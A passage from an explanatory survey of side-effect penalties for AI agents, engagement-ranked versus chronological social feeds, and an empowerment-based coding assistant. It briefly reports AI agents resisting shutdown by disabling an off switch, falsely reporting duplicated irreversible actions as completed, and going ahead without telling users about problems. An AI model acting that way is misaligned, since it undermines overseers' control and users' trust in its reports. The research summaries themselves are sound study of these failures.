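The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so it receives a large penalty. This gives the robot a reason to accept shutdown that, unlike its reason in the off-switch game, doesn't depend on a correct model of the person's reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage changes for the better.

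Turner and colleagues ran five grid tests, and their full method passed all of them. With relative reachability, the robot failed two, disabling its off switch in one and putting a rescued vase back on a belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of baseline and to counting gains as well as losses, and they expect relative reachability to pass all five with the same choices. The tests are therefore weak evidence that preserving the ability to achieve random goals protects more than preserving the ability to reach states.

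*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to much larger worlds with billions of states. It used SafeLife, a benchmark for work on side effects introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so one careless step can set off a long chain of changes. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Its reward didn't depend on the green patterns it passed, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed the green patterns.

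A neural network first learned to compress images of the game, taken from 100,000 random steps, into a single number. The agent's only auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The table compares this agent with one trained the same way but without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% as many |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
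| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

Even a goal with no intended meaning helped. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying a pattern lowers what an agent can achieve on most goals, so the loss can be measured with almost any of them. But the compression network seems to have mattered, since a goal based on a random combination of pixels worked well only in the task where new cells appeared and barely reduced side effects in the others. Agents with four or eight goals did poorly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

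The same experiments also included an agent penalised for any difference from the starting state. In the three worlds without randomly appearing cells, this penalty prevented side effects about as well as the auxiliary goal or better, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared by themselves, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing. The simpler penalty may therefore be good enough in a room where nothing changes unless the robot changes it.

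### Leaving other tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that a robot should avoid side effects because the person may want something else done next. A robot that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it. Their method gives the robot extra reward for being able to complete a random future task from wherever its current task ends. Each future task is to reach some state, and all states are equally likely.

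The method also imagines a second robot that has done nothing so far, to remove the real robot's reason for taking someone's sushi. If the real robot could finish the future task in n steps and the idle one in n′, the reward is γ to the power of max(n, n′). If the diner would eat the sushi when left alone, the idle robot can never finish a task that needs it, so the real robot gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this comparison removes the incentive to interfere when the result of every action is certain.

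The table compares the method with a reward for being able to return to the start, using the average number of unwanted acts per attempt. In the last two columns, the robot collects two or three coins with boxes in the way.

| Extra reward | Taking sushi | Breaking a vase | Trapping a box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
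| For future tasks, without the idle robot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| For future tasks, with the idle robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding a robot for being able to return to the starting state works only if the whole task is reversible. Coins disappear when the robot collects them, so it loses this reward at the first coin and then has no reason to be careful with the boxes. A kitchen robot with the same reward would behave well until it broke the first egg, after which it would get no further penalty for setting fire to the curtains. The future-tasks reward avoids this problem because most other tasks are still possible after a broken egg but not after a fire.

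The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes, and the neural network that replaced it was less reliable. Planning for a known set of tasks can be easier. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot that has to move a block out of the way puts it where it won't obstruct the next task.

### Learning what can be undone

A robot in an unfamiliar house may be unable to tell which of its actions it can reverse. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates reversibility from the order of events. A neural network receives two moments from the same recording in random order and learns to predict which came first. A vase is always intact before it is broken, whereas a door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse. If the network assigns a very high probability to one order, the method treats the change as irreversible.

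One version of the method penalises irreversible changes. Another blocks them by making the agent pick a different action, which suits settings where a single mistake is unacceptable. In simple artificial tasks, the method eliminated side effects even without access to the task reward.

The order of events can also reflect habit. If a robot always dusts before it vacuums, the network may treat dusting after vacuuming as impossible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents whose behaviour varies and changes over time. *Learning to Undo* (2025) raises two further problems. The network compares only moments that are close together, so it can miss a way back that takes many steps, and it uses the same confidence threshold in every situation. The paper replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent returns to an earlier state, and adds an explicit step for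 undoing mistakes.

### What a lived-in room reveals

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) protects the vase by inferring what its owner wants. If someone has been living in a room, its state is evidence about their wishes. A vase still standing in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking round it.

Their robot sees only the room as the person left it, s₀. For each possible set of preferences θ, it considers everything the person might have done beforehand and adds up the probabilities of the histories that end in s₀:

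P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history ending in s₀ | θ).

The method assumes the person is noisily rational and looks for the preferences that best explain the state of the room, taking a prior into account. It then adds the inferred reward to the task reward.

Suppose someone has crossed a room ten times, and half of the direct routes go through the vase. If they didn't care about the vase, its chance of surviving was (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If they did care, it would almost certainly have survived. An intact vase is therefore about a thousand times more likely if they cared.

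Shah and colleagues compared this robot with one that had a relative reachability penalty and another that had a penalty for any change in the room's features.

| Test | Any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Moving toy train | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Apples to pick | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
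| Batteries, with the train in the task reward | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
| Batteries, without the train in the task reward | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Vase far from the person's route | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

In the first test, each robot had to reach a door, and the shortest path led through a vase. All three robots went around it. Relative reachability worked as it did in the four-state example, while the inferring robot concluded that the person had deliberately avoided the vase.

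The second test added a toy train that would break if the robot stepped on it. The robot with a penalty for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. Relative reachability protected the train because the robot couldn't have repaired it. The inferring robot also left the train intact, because the person had. It gave no importance to the train's position, because that didn't help explain the person's behaviour.

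In the apple test, none of the three robots had a task reward. The basket had been empty before the person arrived and now held two apples. The inferring robot concluded that the person wanted apples and picked more. The other two robots picked none because they had only penalties, which can only give a robot reasons to avoid things.

In the battery tests, the train stopped after ten steps unless it got a new battery. Putting one in was irreversible because nobody restocked the batteries. When the task reward covered keeping the train running, a robot with a small enough penalty put a battery in. When the reward covered only reaching a door, the robot let the train stop under either penalty. The inferring robot saw that one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so it delivered the other battery. It also inferred that the person disliked batteries, because that explained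 the missing one almost as well as wanting the train to run did. This mistake did no harm here, but a robot that acted on it elsewhere might throw away a full packet of batteries.

In the last test, the vase stood where the robot had reason to go but the person did not. It would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so finding it intact gave no evidence either way. The inferring robot gave the vase almost no importance and broke it. Relative reachability protected it, as in the first test, because the penalty doesn't depend on where the person has been.

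Surprisingly, the robot spared this vase when it wasn't told where the person had started. Shah and colleagues gave it that information in the main tests. Without it, the robot had to consider every possible starting point. Some of the routes it imagined went past the vase, so the unbroken vase was again evidence that the person wanted it intact. The robot still picked the apples and delivered the battery.

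### Why the comparison favoured inference

Shah and colleagues gave their robot the rules of the environment and a list of features a person might care about, such as the number of broken vases and whether the train worked. The list always included the features that mattered. If broken vases had been missing, the robot couldn't have learned to avoid them, just as the cleaning robot that recorded only dust couldn't learn about naps. Relative reachability needs the rules but not the list. The results therefore show what inference can do with the right features, but not how it would compare with a penalty when a feature is missing.

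The inferring robot also has to assume how long the person has been active. If it assumes too short a time, almost any preference could explain what it sees. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much the person wants something done. For example, it would conclude that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps didn't want them much.

Some wishes leave no evidence of this kind. People want oxygen in the air, but they did nothing to put it there, so the robot wouldn't infer this wish. A penalty on irreversible change could still protect the air, provided the robot's description of the world includes it.

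The inferring robot did not interfere with the toy train. Krakovna and colleagues had expected it to interfere when the environment changes by itself, because it learns from the starting state. But a train moving along a track is an easier case than a diner about to eat sushi, where a robot might infer from the uneaten dish that people want it left uneaten.

In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) removed the need for a hand-written list of features by learning the features and simulating a person's actions backwards in time. Their program could reproduce a simulated robot's movement skill from a single state that the skill had led to. This is impressive, but reproducing a skill is different from noticing that someone wants a vase left alone.

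The two approaches can also work together. The far-away vase broke because the robot had no evidence that the person cared about it and assumed they didn't. The robot would have needed to start by assuming that people usually mind when things break for good. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a side-effects reward as this kind of prior for a learned goal model. Evidence such as a missing battery could then override the assumption, and the penalty would apply where there was no evidence.

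### Wanted losses and reversible harms

Irreversible acts that someone wants but doesn't mention are harder to handle than ones they ask for, such as making an omelette. If the retired man asks his robot to tidy the kitchen, he probably wants it to throw away the mouldy bread, though he may not think to say so. A robot with a strong penalty for irreversible changes might put the bread back in the bread bin.

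The weight on the penalty, β, decides many of these cases, and it can carry hidden information about what people want. In the 2018 tests, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences. The robot never saw that score, but a designer setting up a new robot in a home wouldn't have it either. Their 2020 rule is more practical because it uses the largest weight that still lets the robot complete its task, though finding that weight still requires trying different ones. In SafeLife, an agent with too large a weight stopped moving.

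A penalty on irreversible change also permits harms that the robot can undo. Suppose the robot puts the man's glasses on a high shelf that only it can reach, five steps from the table. The man may be unable to read all morning, but there is no penalty if γ is 1, and even if γ is 0.99, the reachability of having the glasses on the table falls only from 1 to 0.95.

This happens because the penalty measures what the robot can do, whereas an empowerment-based assistant would measure the man's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same point about future tasks and attainable utility preservation, and bases its own safety rule on harm to the person receiving care. Counting only the robot's abilities can also leave bystanders unprotected.

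### Undo buttons for software agents

Some of these distinctions are easier to make for software agents, because designers can often specify how to reverse an action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing (reading a calendar), those that are exactly reversible (renaming a file), those that may require a fee to put right (cancelling a booking), and those that leave a permanent effect. The paper proves that if the user's wishes change after an agent has taken an action it can't exactly reverse, no better plan can remove the loss. Designers can reduce such losses only by changing the tools or by postponing the irreversible steps. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also proposes reversibility classes for agents' actions and cites relative reachability as earlier work.

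Agents don't reliably distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions by themselves. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested what they do when a fault leaves it unclear whether an action went through. They were no more careful about repeating an irreversible action, such as sending an email or posting a comment, than a reversible one. In 90 per cent of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

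In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of mistakes, and the agents often over-corrected, damaging work that was correct. A safeguard that blocked deletions and other irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again reduced this over-correction by about 72 per cent. A written rule requiring agents to find evidence before reversing verified work reduced it by about 69 per cent and also led to fewer false confessions. Neither safeguard involves inferring what the user wants, so the comparison doesn't show whether inference would have worked better.

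*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents and substantially reduced ethical violations in text games while preserving reward. Its penalty replaces random goals with scores from several overseers, which can include judgements about what is safe or appropriate, so the result isn't evidence that random goals would be enough.

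Even reading something can have irreversible effects. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in situations where doing so prevents a change they will need to make later. Earlier evaluations treated an unnecessary read as a wasted step at worst.

Being able to undo an action may also make an agent less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools could leave out information relevant to a request. In one condition, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user about the problem in at most half of those runs, and a user who doesn't know about a problem has little reason to undo the action.

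## Do recommender systems serve users better when they infer less?

A bad recommendation is usually easy to undo, because the user can scroll past it. Recommender systems can therefore tolerate many wrong guesses. Social media platforms rely mainly on guessing, through engagement ranking, which orders content by predicted clicks, viewing time, replies and similar behaviour. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes Twitter's version from April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Engagement ranking is a learned goal model, because it treats what people do as evidence of what they want to see.

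Platforms can also use structural proxies. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, buttons and settings let users tell the system what they want, and a longer or more varied list of suggestions gives them more options. All of these still reflect the user's wishes to some degree. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user chose to follow, so someone who follows 300 football fans will read about football, but it doesn't estimate which of those posts the person would most like to see.

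### Why people watch more than they want to

Clicks can be a poor guide to what people want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate this with a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. They assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so any harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour.

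In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. If a video appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the thoughtful side decides whether to leave. Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a video to the thoughtful side while it is still interested.
- q is the probability that it is still interested after each video.
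- p is the probability that a video appeals to the impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.
- W is the value of what the user could have done instead of watching one video.

A session has two parts. The user first watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average before losing interest, and each is worth v − W more than doing something else. Impulse then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each of those costs W. The expected number of videos T and the expected benefit S are therefore

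T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The thoughtful side also decides whether to open the app, and it doesn't open it if S would be negative. The table shows four feeds in which v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
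| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that only counted videos would rate the second and third feeds almost equally good. If it kept making the third feed harder to stop watching, sessions would grow to ten videos, where the user gains nothing, and then the user would suddenly quit.

Session length can be a misleading measure of benefit even when nobody is impulsive. A single repair video that solves the user's problem and has a value of 5 gives a benefit of 4. A series with a q of 0.75 and a value of 1.5 per video keeps the user watching for four videos but gives a benefit of only 2.

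Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best feed, it is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable content. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly optimal. Learning from viewing time might therefore work well for science lectures and badly for celebrity gossip.

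Their remedies mostly involve finding out more about the user. In the third feed, the user wanted five videos and watched nine. A platform could discover this by asking, and it could also check whether fewer people open the app as sessions get longer.

A change that doesn't require a model of the user's goal can also help, but whether it does depends on the content. Suppose one item in five is a break that lasts as long as a video, has no value and lets the user's thoughtful side decide whether to leave. These breaks would raise the benefit from 1 to about 2 in the third feed but lower it from 5 to 3.75 in the first.

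Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only the thoughtful side's wishes count. That assumption can't be inferred from behaviour alone, and neither can the assumption that the man in the kitchen acts in his own interest.

### What changes with a chronological feed

Three studies have compared engagement ranking with a chronological feed on real platforms. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed and others kept the default. The experiment ran from October to December 2020 and included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023). Academics ran it with Meta, which owns both platforms.

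In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed together. (Smitha Milli also led the 2017 study of obedient robots.)

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X (formerly Twitter) independently of the company in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid people to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About 85 per cent of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

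The table gives some effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people or posts typically differ. A shift of 0.1 SD would put an average person ahead of about 54 per cent of the group.

| | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Twitter, early 2023 | X, summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 44,000 | 806 | 4,965 |
| Time and activity | Substantially lower with the chronological feed | – | 0.14 SD higher after switching to the algorithm, no significant change after switching away |
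| Satisfaction | – | Algorithm's tweets rated 0.06 SD higher overall, but its political tweets 0.18 SD lower | No significant change in wellbeing |
| Hostility | Uncivil content on Facebook almost halved with the chronological feed | Algorithm's tweets 0.24 SD more hostile to political opponents | – |
| Political attitudes | No significant change in polarization | Readers felt 0.17 SD worse about opponents after the algorithm's tweets | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative after switching to the algorithm, no significant change after switching away |

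Engagement ranking clearly keeps people on a platform for longer, but it is less clear what they would otherwise do with the time. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube. They may have wanted better recommendations than the chronological feed gave them, or something as hard to stop watching as the ranked feed.

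A small intervention can also change usage a lot. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that deactivating Facebook or switching to a chronological feed reduced use and engagement by roughly 20 to 50 per cent. It also describes a campaign on a video platform that affected at most one in 400 recommendations. Total use still rose by about 2 per cent during the campaign week, and night-time use by nearly 15 per cent. A platform that treated viewing time as satisfaction would count the extra night-time viewing as a success.

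Engagement ranking loses nearly all of its advantage over a chronological feed when people are asked what they want to see. Milli and colleagues showed participants tweets and asked whether they wanted to see others like them when they used Twitter. By this measure, Twitter's algorithm did slightly better than the chronological feed overall but worse on political tweets, so it probably did better on the rest. For some content, then, even a flawed learned model of the user's goal can work better than no model.

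The algorithm's tweets also made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey. Anger rose most, by 0.27 SD, while happiness rose by 0.12 SD. On X, switching feeds in either direction had no significant effect on wellbeing, but a question about life satisfaction is a coarse measure of a feed's effects.

A chronological feed can be worse in some ways than a ranked one. On Facebook, it showed users much less uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. A post's age is no guide to whether it is true, and a ranking algorithm can be designed to demote unreliable sources.

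Ranking may still have political effects, even though Facebook and Instagram users' attitudes didn't change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a companion experiment that reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. It also found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party. People get political information from many places, and three months may be too short to change views they have held for years.

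### The algorithm's influence on whom people follow

The X experiment suggests another reason turning an algorithm off may change little. Beforehand, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to one of the two feeds, which let them measure the effect of switching in each direction.

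People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions. Of these, 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also became more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime. Party identification and hostility between parties didn't change. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that these effects were small by the usual standards, though they appeared after only seven weeks. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable change in the other direction.

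Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed had fewer posts from news outlets than the chronological feed (11 per cent instead of 27 per cent) and more from political activists (27 per cent instead of 21 or 22 per cent). People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. In the chronological feeds these people would now see, posts from conservative accounts were 60 per cent more common than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

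A chronological feed can preserve the algorithm's earlier influence, since the accounts a user followed because of the ranking stay on their list after they turn it off. Someone who has used the algorithm for years can't easily tell whom they would have followed without it.

This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were slightly older, used X more and were more likely to have been to college. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much control people wanted.

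It is also hard to say whether the change served users badly, since someone who discovers a new activist may be glad they did. But engagement ranking helps create the behaviour it learns from. If a user follows a recommended account, the platform may treat the follow as evidence of a wish the user didn't have before the recommendation.

None of these studies changed the feed for everyone. People with a chronological feed on Facebook still saw posts that their friends had found through algorithmic feeds and shared. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed for a whole platform. On average, each user retweeted 1.5 fewer posts, but engagement rose in about a third of the months. A trial in a single month could therefore be misleading.

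### Is inference the problem, or the signal?

Engagement ranking might serve people badly because platforms shouldn't infer what users want, or only because engagement is the wrong evidence to infer it from. Milli and colleagues asked participants about each tweet, so their study can partly test which explanation is right.

They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the participant didn't want to see them. They then built a feed from the ten highest-scoring of each participant's roughly 20 tweets, breaking ties at random. If someone said yes to seven tweets and was indifferent to eight, the feed contained the seven and three of the eight.

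This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility towards political opponents than the engagement-ranked feed. Both feeds were personalised and differed only in the signal used for ranking, which suggests that much of the trouble with engagement ranking comes from its signal.

The test has limits, though. Participants had already rated every tweet in the feed, so the researchers didn't have to infer anything. A real platform would have to predict ratings for millions of new posts, with far fewer survey answers than clicks to learn from, and some predictions would be wrong. The feed was also bound to do well on stated preferences, because the researchers used those same answers to build it. And about half the available tweets came from engagement ranking.

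There is some evidence that predicting survey answers works in practice. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many platforms already predict such answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to keep using the platform. Expert agreement is weaker evidence than a published experiment, but these platforms have an obvious interest in keeping their users.

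Even a better signal of what the user wants doesn't protect other people. The feed based on stated preferences was less hostile almost entirely because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. It also showed fewer tweets from political opponents. If readers like to see their opponents insulted, a system that accurately infers this will show them more of those insults.

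Milli and colleagues partly solved this by changing how the feed broke ties. When a participant rated several tweets equally, the feed favoured those without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. Because the rule applied only to ties, it didn't override any stated preference.

Designers can also change a feed without modelling individual users any better. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with engagement-based, chronological and "diversified" feeds, in which researchers analysed about 20 million posts. The diversified feed gave less prominence to people who post constantly, and it showed fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones. People still enjoyed the platform. Such a feed needs no estimate of what each user wants, but its designers have to decide what counts as toxic.

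Experiments like this can make a new feed look better than it is if people who dislike it drop out. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, using a browser extension that changed people's feeds. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Some of the others may have disliked the extension rather than the new feed, but we can learn little from the results about people who left after a day.

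### Do user controls work?

A button marked "Not interested" lets the user correct a recommender system, as an order lets someone correct a robot. The correction helps only if the system acts on it. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Ricks and McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation studied YouTube recommendations to 22,722 volunteers. They compared volunteers who used YouTube's feedback buttons with volunteers whose clicks sent YouTube no feedback. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented only 11 per cent.

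When a user clicks "Not interested" on a single video, the system has to infer whether they disliked the topic, the presenter, the volume or something else. A request to block the channel is easy to carry out because the user has specified exactly what to remove.

Newer controls let people describe what they want in plain language. *CLEAR* (2026) tested one on Instagram. When a user suppressed a topic, the system applied Instagram's existing filter and also demoted similar content. Compared with the filter alone, the topic reappeared 11.8 per cent less often on the same day and 24 per cent less often after 28 days. Here inference helped the system carry out the user's request. Someone who asks to see no more diet videos probably doesn't want a video called "what I eat in a day" either, but a filter that only looks for the word "diet" would let it through.

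People don't necessarily want to write their own instructions. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) tested a conversational control on adults in the United States and Canada over several months. In 76 per cent of interactions, users chose a suggestion the software had prepared for the situation. Compared with fixed feedback options, the full system increased people's consumption of content about new interests by 0.16 per cent. The increase was statistically significant but tiny for each person.

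*Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) describes a three-month trial in which users of an Asian shopping site could type commands. The largest improvement for any group of users was 3.3 per cent. Chronically dissatisfied users benefited less, and the paper concludes that they need changes to the product as well as better recommendations.

Users also have trouble predicting what their own instructions will do. A person who asks for "news about science" may forget to exclude advertisements for vitamins. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), software interviewed people about the feed they wanted on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, and asked about gaps and unusual cases. Participants significantly preferred the resulting feeds to ones they had described without help. Unlike CLIPS in the gem game, this software asked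 users questions before acting.

More settings don't always give people more control. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 250 people adjusted sliders for the values they wanted their X feed to reflect. Some had one to five sliders, and others had all 19. The researchers then showed each person the new feed beside the original, without labels. In earlier pilot tests, people's ability to recognise their own feed had begun to level off after a few sliders.

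*PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) had ten people compare three sets of controls for a Bluesky feed, each adding to the one before. Having more controls didn't necessarily feel like more work. Whether people could check what a control had done and fix mistakes mattered more. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but the finding fits the Minecraft study, where people were impressed that the assistant learned from a single correction. A "Not interested" button usually doesn't show what it has done, so a user can't tell whether it failed or just needs more time.

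### When more choice or less data makes things worse

If a video site shows 20 suggestions instead of five, the user's empowerment over the next step rises from 2.3 to 4.3 bits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the longer list may still be worse for the user. Each suggestion has a probability p of triggering an impulsive click, so with d suggestions, the probability that at least one does so is

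1 − (1 − p)ᵈ.

If p is 10 per cent, this is 41 per cent with five suggestions and 88 per cent with 20. More suggestions also make it likelier that the thoughtful side finds something good, but that side gets to choose less often. One advantage of a list over autoplay is that having to choose interrupts the impulse to keep watching.

For this reason, the number of suggestions that maximises viewing is usually higher than the number that is best for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it is lower, because people with more to choose from can become pickier and leave sooner. A designer therefore can't find the best number for the user by counting options or measuring viewing time.

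Long lists can cause trouble even when users aren't impulsive. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Iyengar and Lepper let shoppers taste from either 6 or 24 jams. Of those who stopped at the stall, 30 per cent bought jam when there were 6 kinds and 3 per cent when there were 24. But Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. Extra options sometimes help people and sometimes overwhelm them, so the number of options alone is a poor guide to how well a site serves its users.

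The strongest evidence for personalised inference comes from shopping. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), Sun, Yuan and colleagues stopped Alibaba's homepage from using personal data to recommend products to a random group of customers. The study covered 555,800 people. Recommendations became more concentrated on the same products, and clicks, browsing and purchases fell sharply. Small sellers with specialised products lost the most.

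Alibaba itself wants sales, so they don't prove that customers were better off with personal recommendations. Customers might have regretted some of the lost purchases. Still, paying for something takes more thought than lingering on a video, and customers can often return what they don't like, so a purchase is probably a better signal of what someone wants than two minutes spent on an angry tweet.

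The homepage without personal data was also a weak version of helping without a goal model. It still had to show a few products from an enormous catalogue, and it showed those that suited the average customer. Asking people what they were looking for might have worked better. Customers could still search for anything on the site, so an assistant that counted the products they could reach would have detected no loss.

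## Does the finding hold for language-model assistants?

A bad code suggestion, like a bad recommendation, is easy to reject, but the programmer has to read it first. If an assistant writes five correct lines and then starts on the wrong function, a programmer who accepts the whole block has to find and fix the mistake. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* addresses this with Empower, a method that trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable part.

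### Stopping where the text becomes hard to predict

Empower starts from finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and treats everything before the cut as the text the programmer has typed so far. A language model then estimates the probability of each token that follows, where a token is a word, a symbol or part of a word. Empower keeps the longest stretch of i tokens for which

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η,

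where η is a threshold set by the designer. The assistant trains on these stretches and so learns where to stop.

When η is 0.32, the combined probability of the stretch must stay above about 80 per cent. Suppose a programmer has typed "for i in range" and the finished program continues as follows (the probabilities are invented).

| Next token | Probability | Combined probability | Bits so far |
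|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 99% | 99% | 0.01 |
| n | 92% | 91% | 0.13 |
| ) | 97% | 88% | 0.18 |
| : | 99% | 87% | 0.19 |
| if | 30% | 26% | 1.93 |

The training example ends at the colon, and the programmer decides what the loop does. The rule can also end a stretch where there is nothing to decide, because small uncertainties about each token add up. If every token had a probability of 98 per cent, the stretch would end after ten tokens.

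The link to effective empowerment is that an action can't carry more information than its entropy. If x is the programmer's next token and y is the later text, then

I(x; y | text so far) = H(x | text so far) − H(x | y, text so far) ≤ H(x | text so far).

Typing a nearly certain token gives the programmer almost no control over the program, so the assistant might as well type it. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from one sample, the token that came next, and call this a rough approximation.

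The bound works in only one direction, because a token that is hard to predict may still matter very little. The name of a variable can be as unpredictable as the choice of algorithm, and the assistant would stop at both. The method also never measures how much control the programmer has after accepting a suggestion. It assumes that a programmer who doesn't have to write the routine text will reach the important choices sooner.

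### Simulated programmers and 18 real ones

Empower is meant to learn from text that people wrote, but the simulated tests used programs written by a language model. The researchers had the model attempt 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, trained the assistants on the programs it wrote, and tested them on 554 other contest problems. The same model played the programmer in these tests, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then writing up to ten tokens of its own.

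One group of rival assistants learned by imitation to write the programmer's next 10 tokens, next 20 tokens, or a random number of tokens up to 30. Another group had no extra training, and some had a limit on suggestion length. The table shows the share of problems solved, with the best result from each group of rivals.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Imitation | No extra training |
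|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

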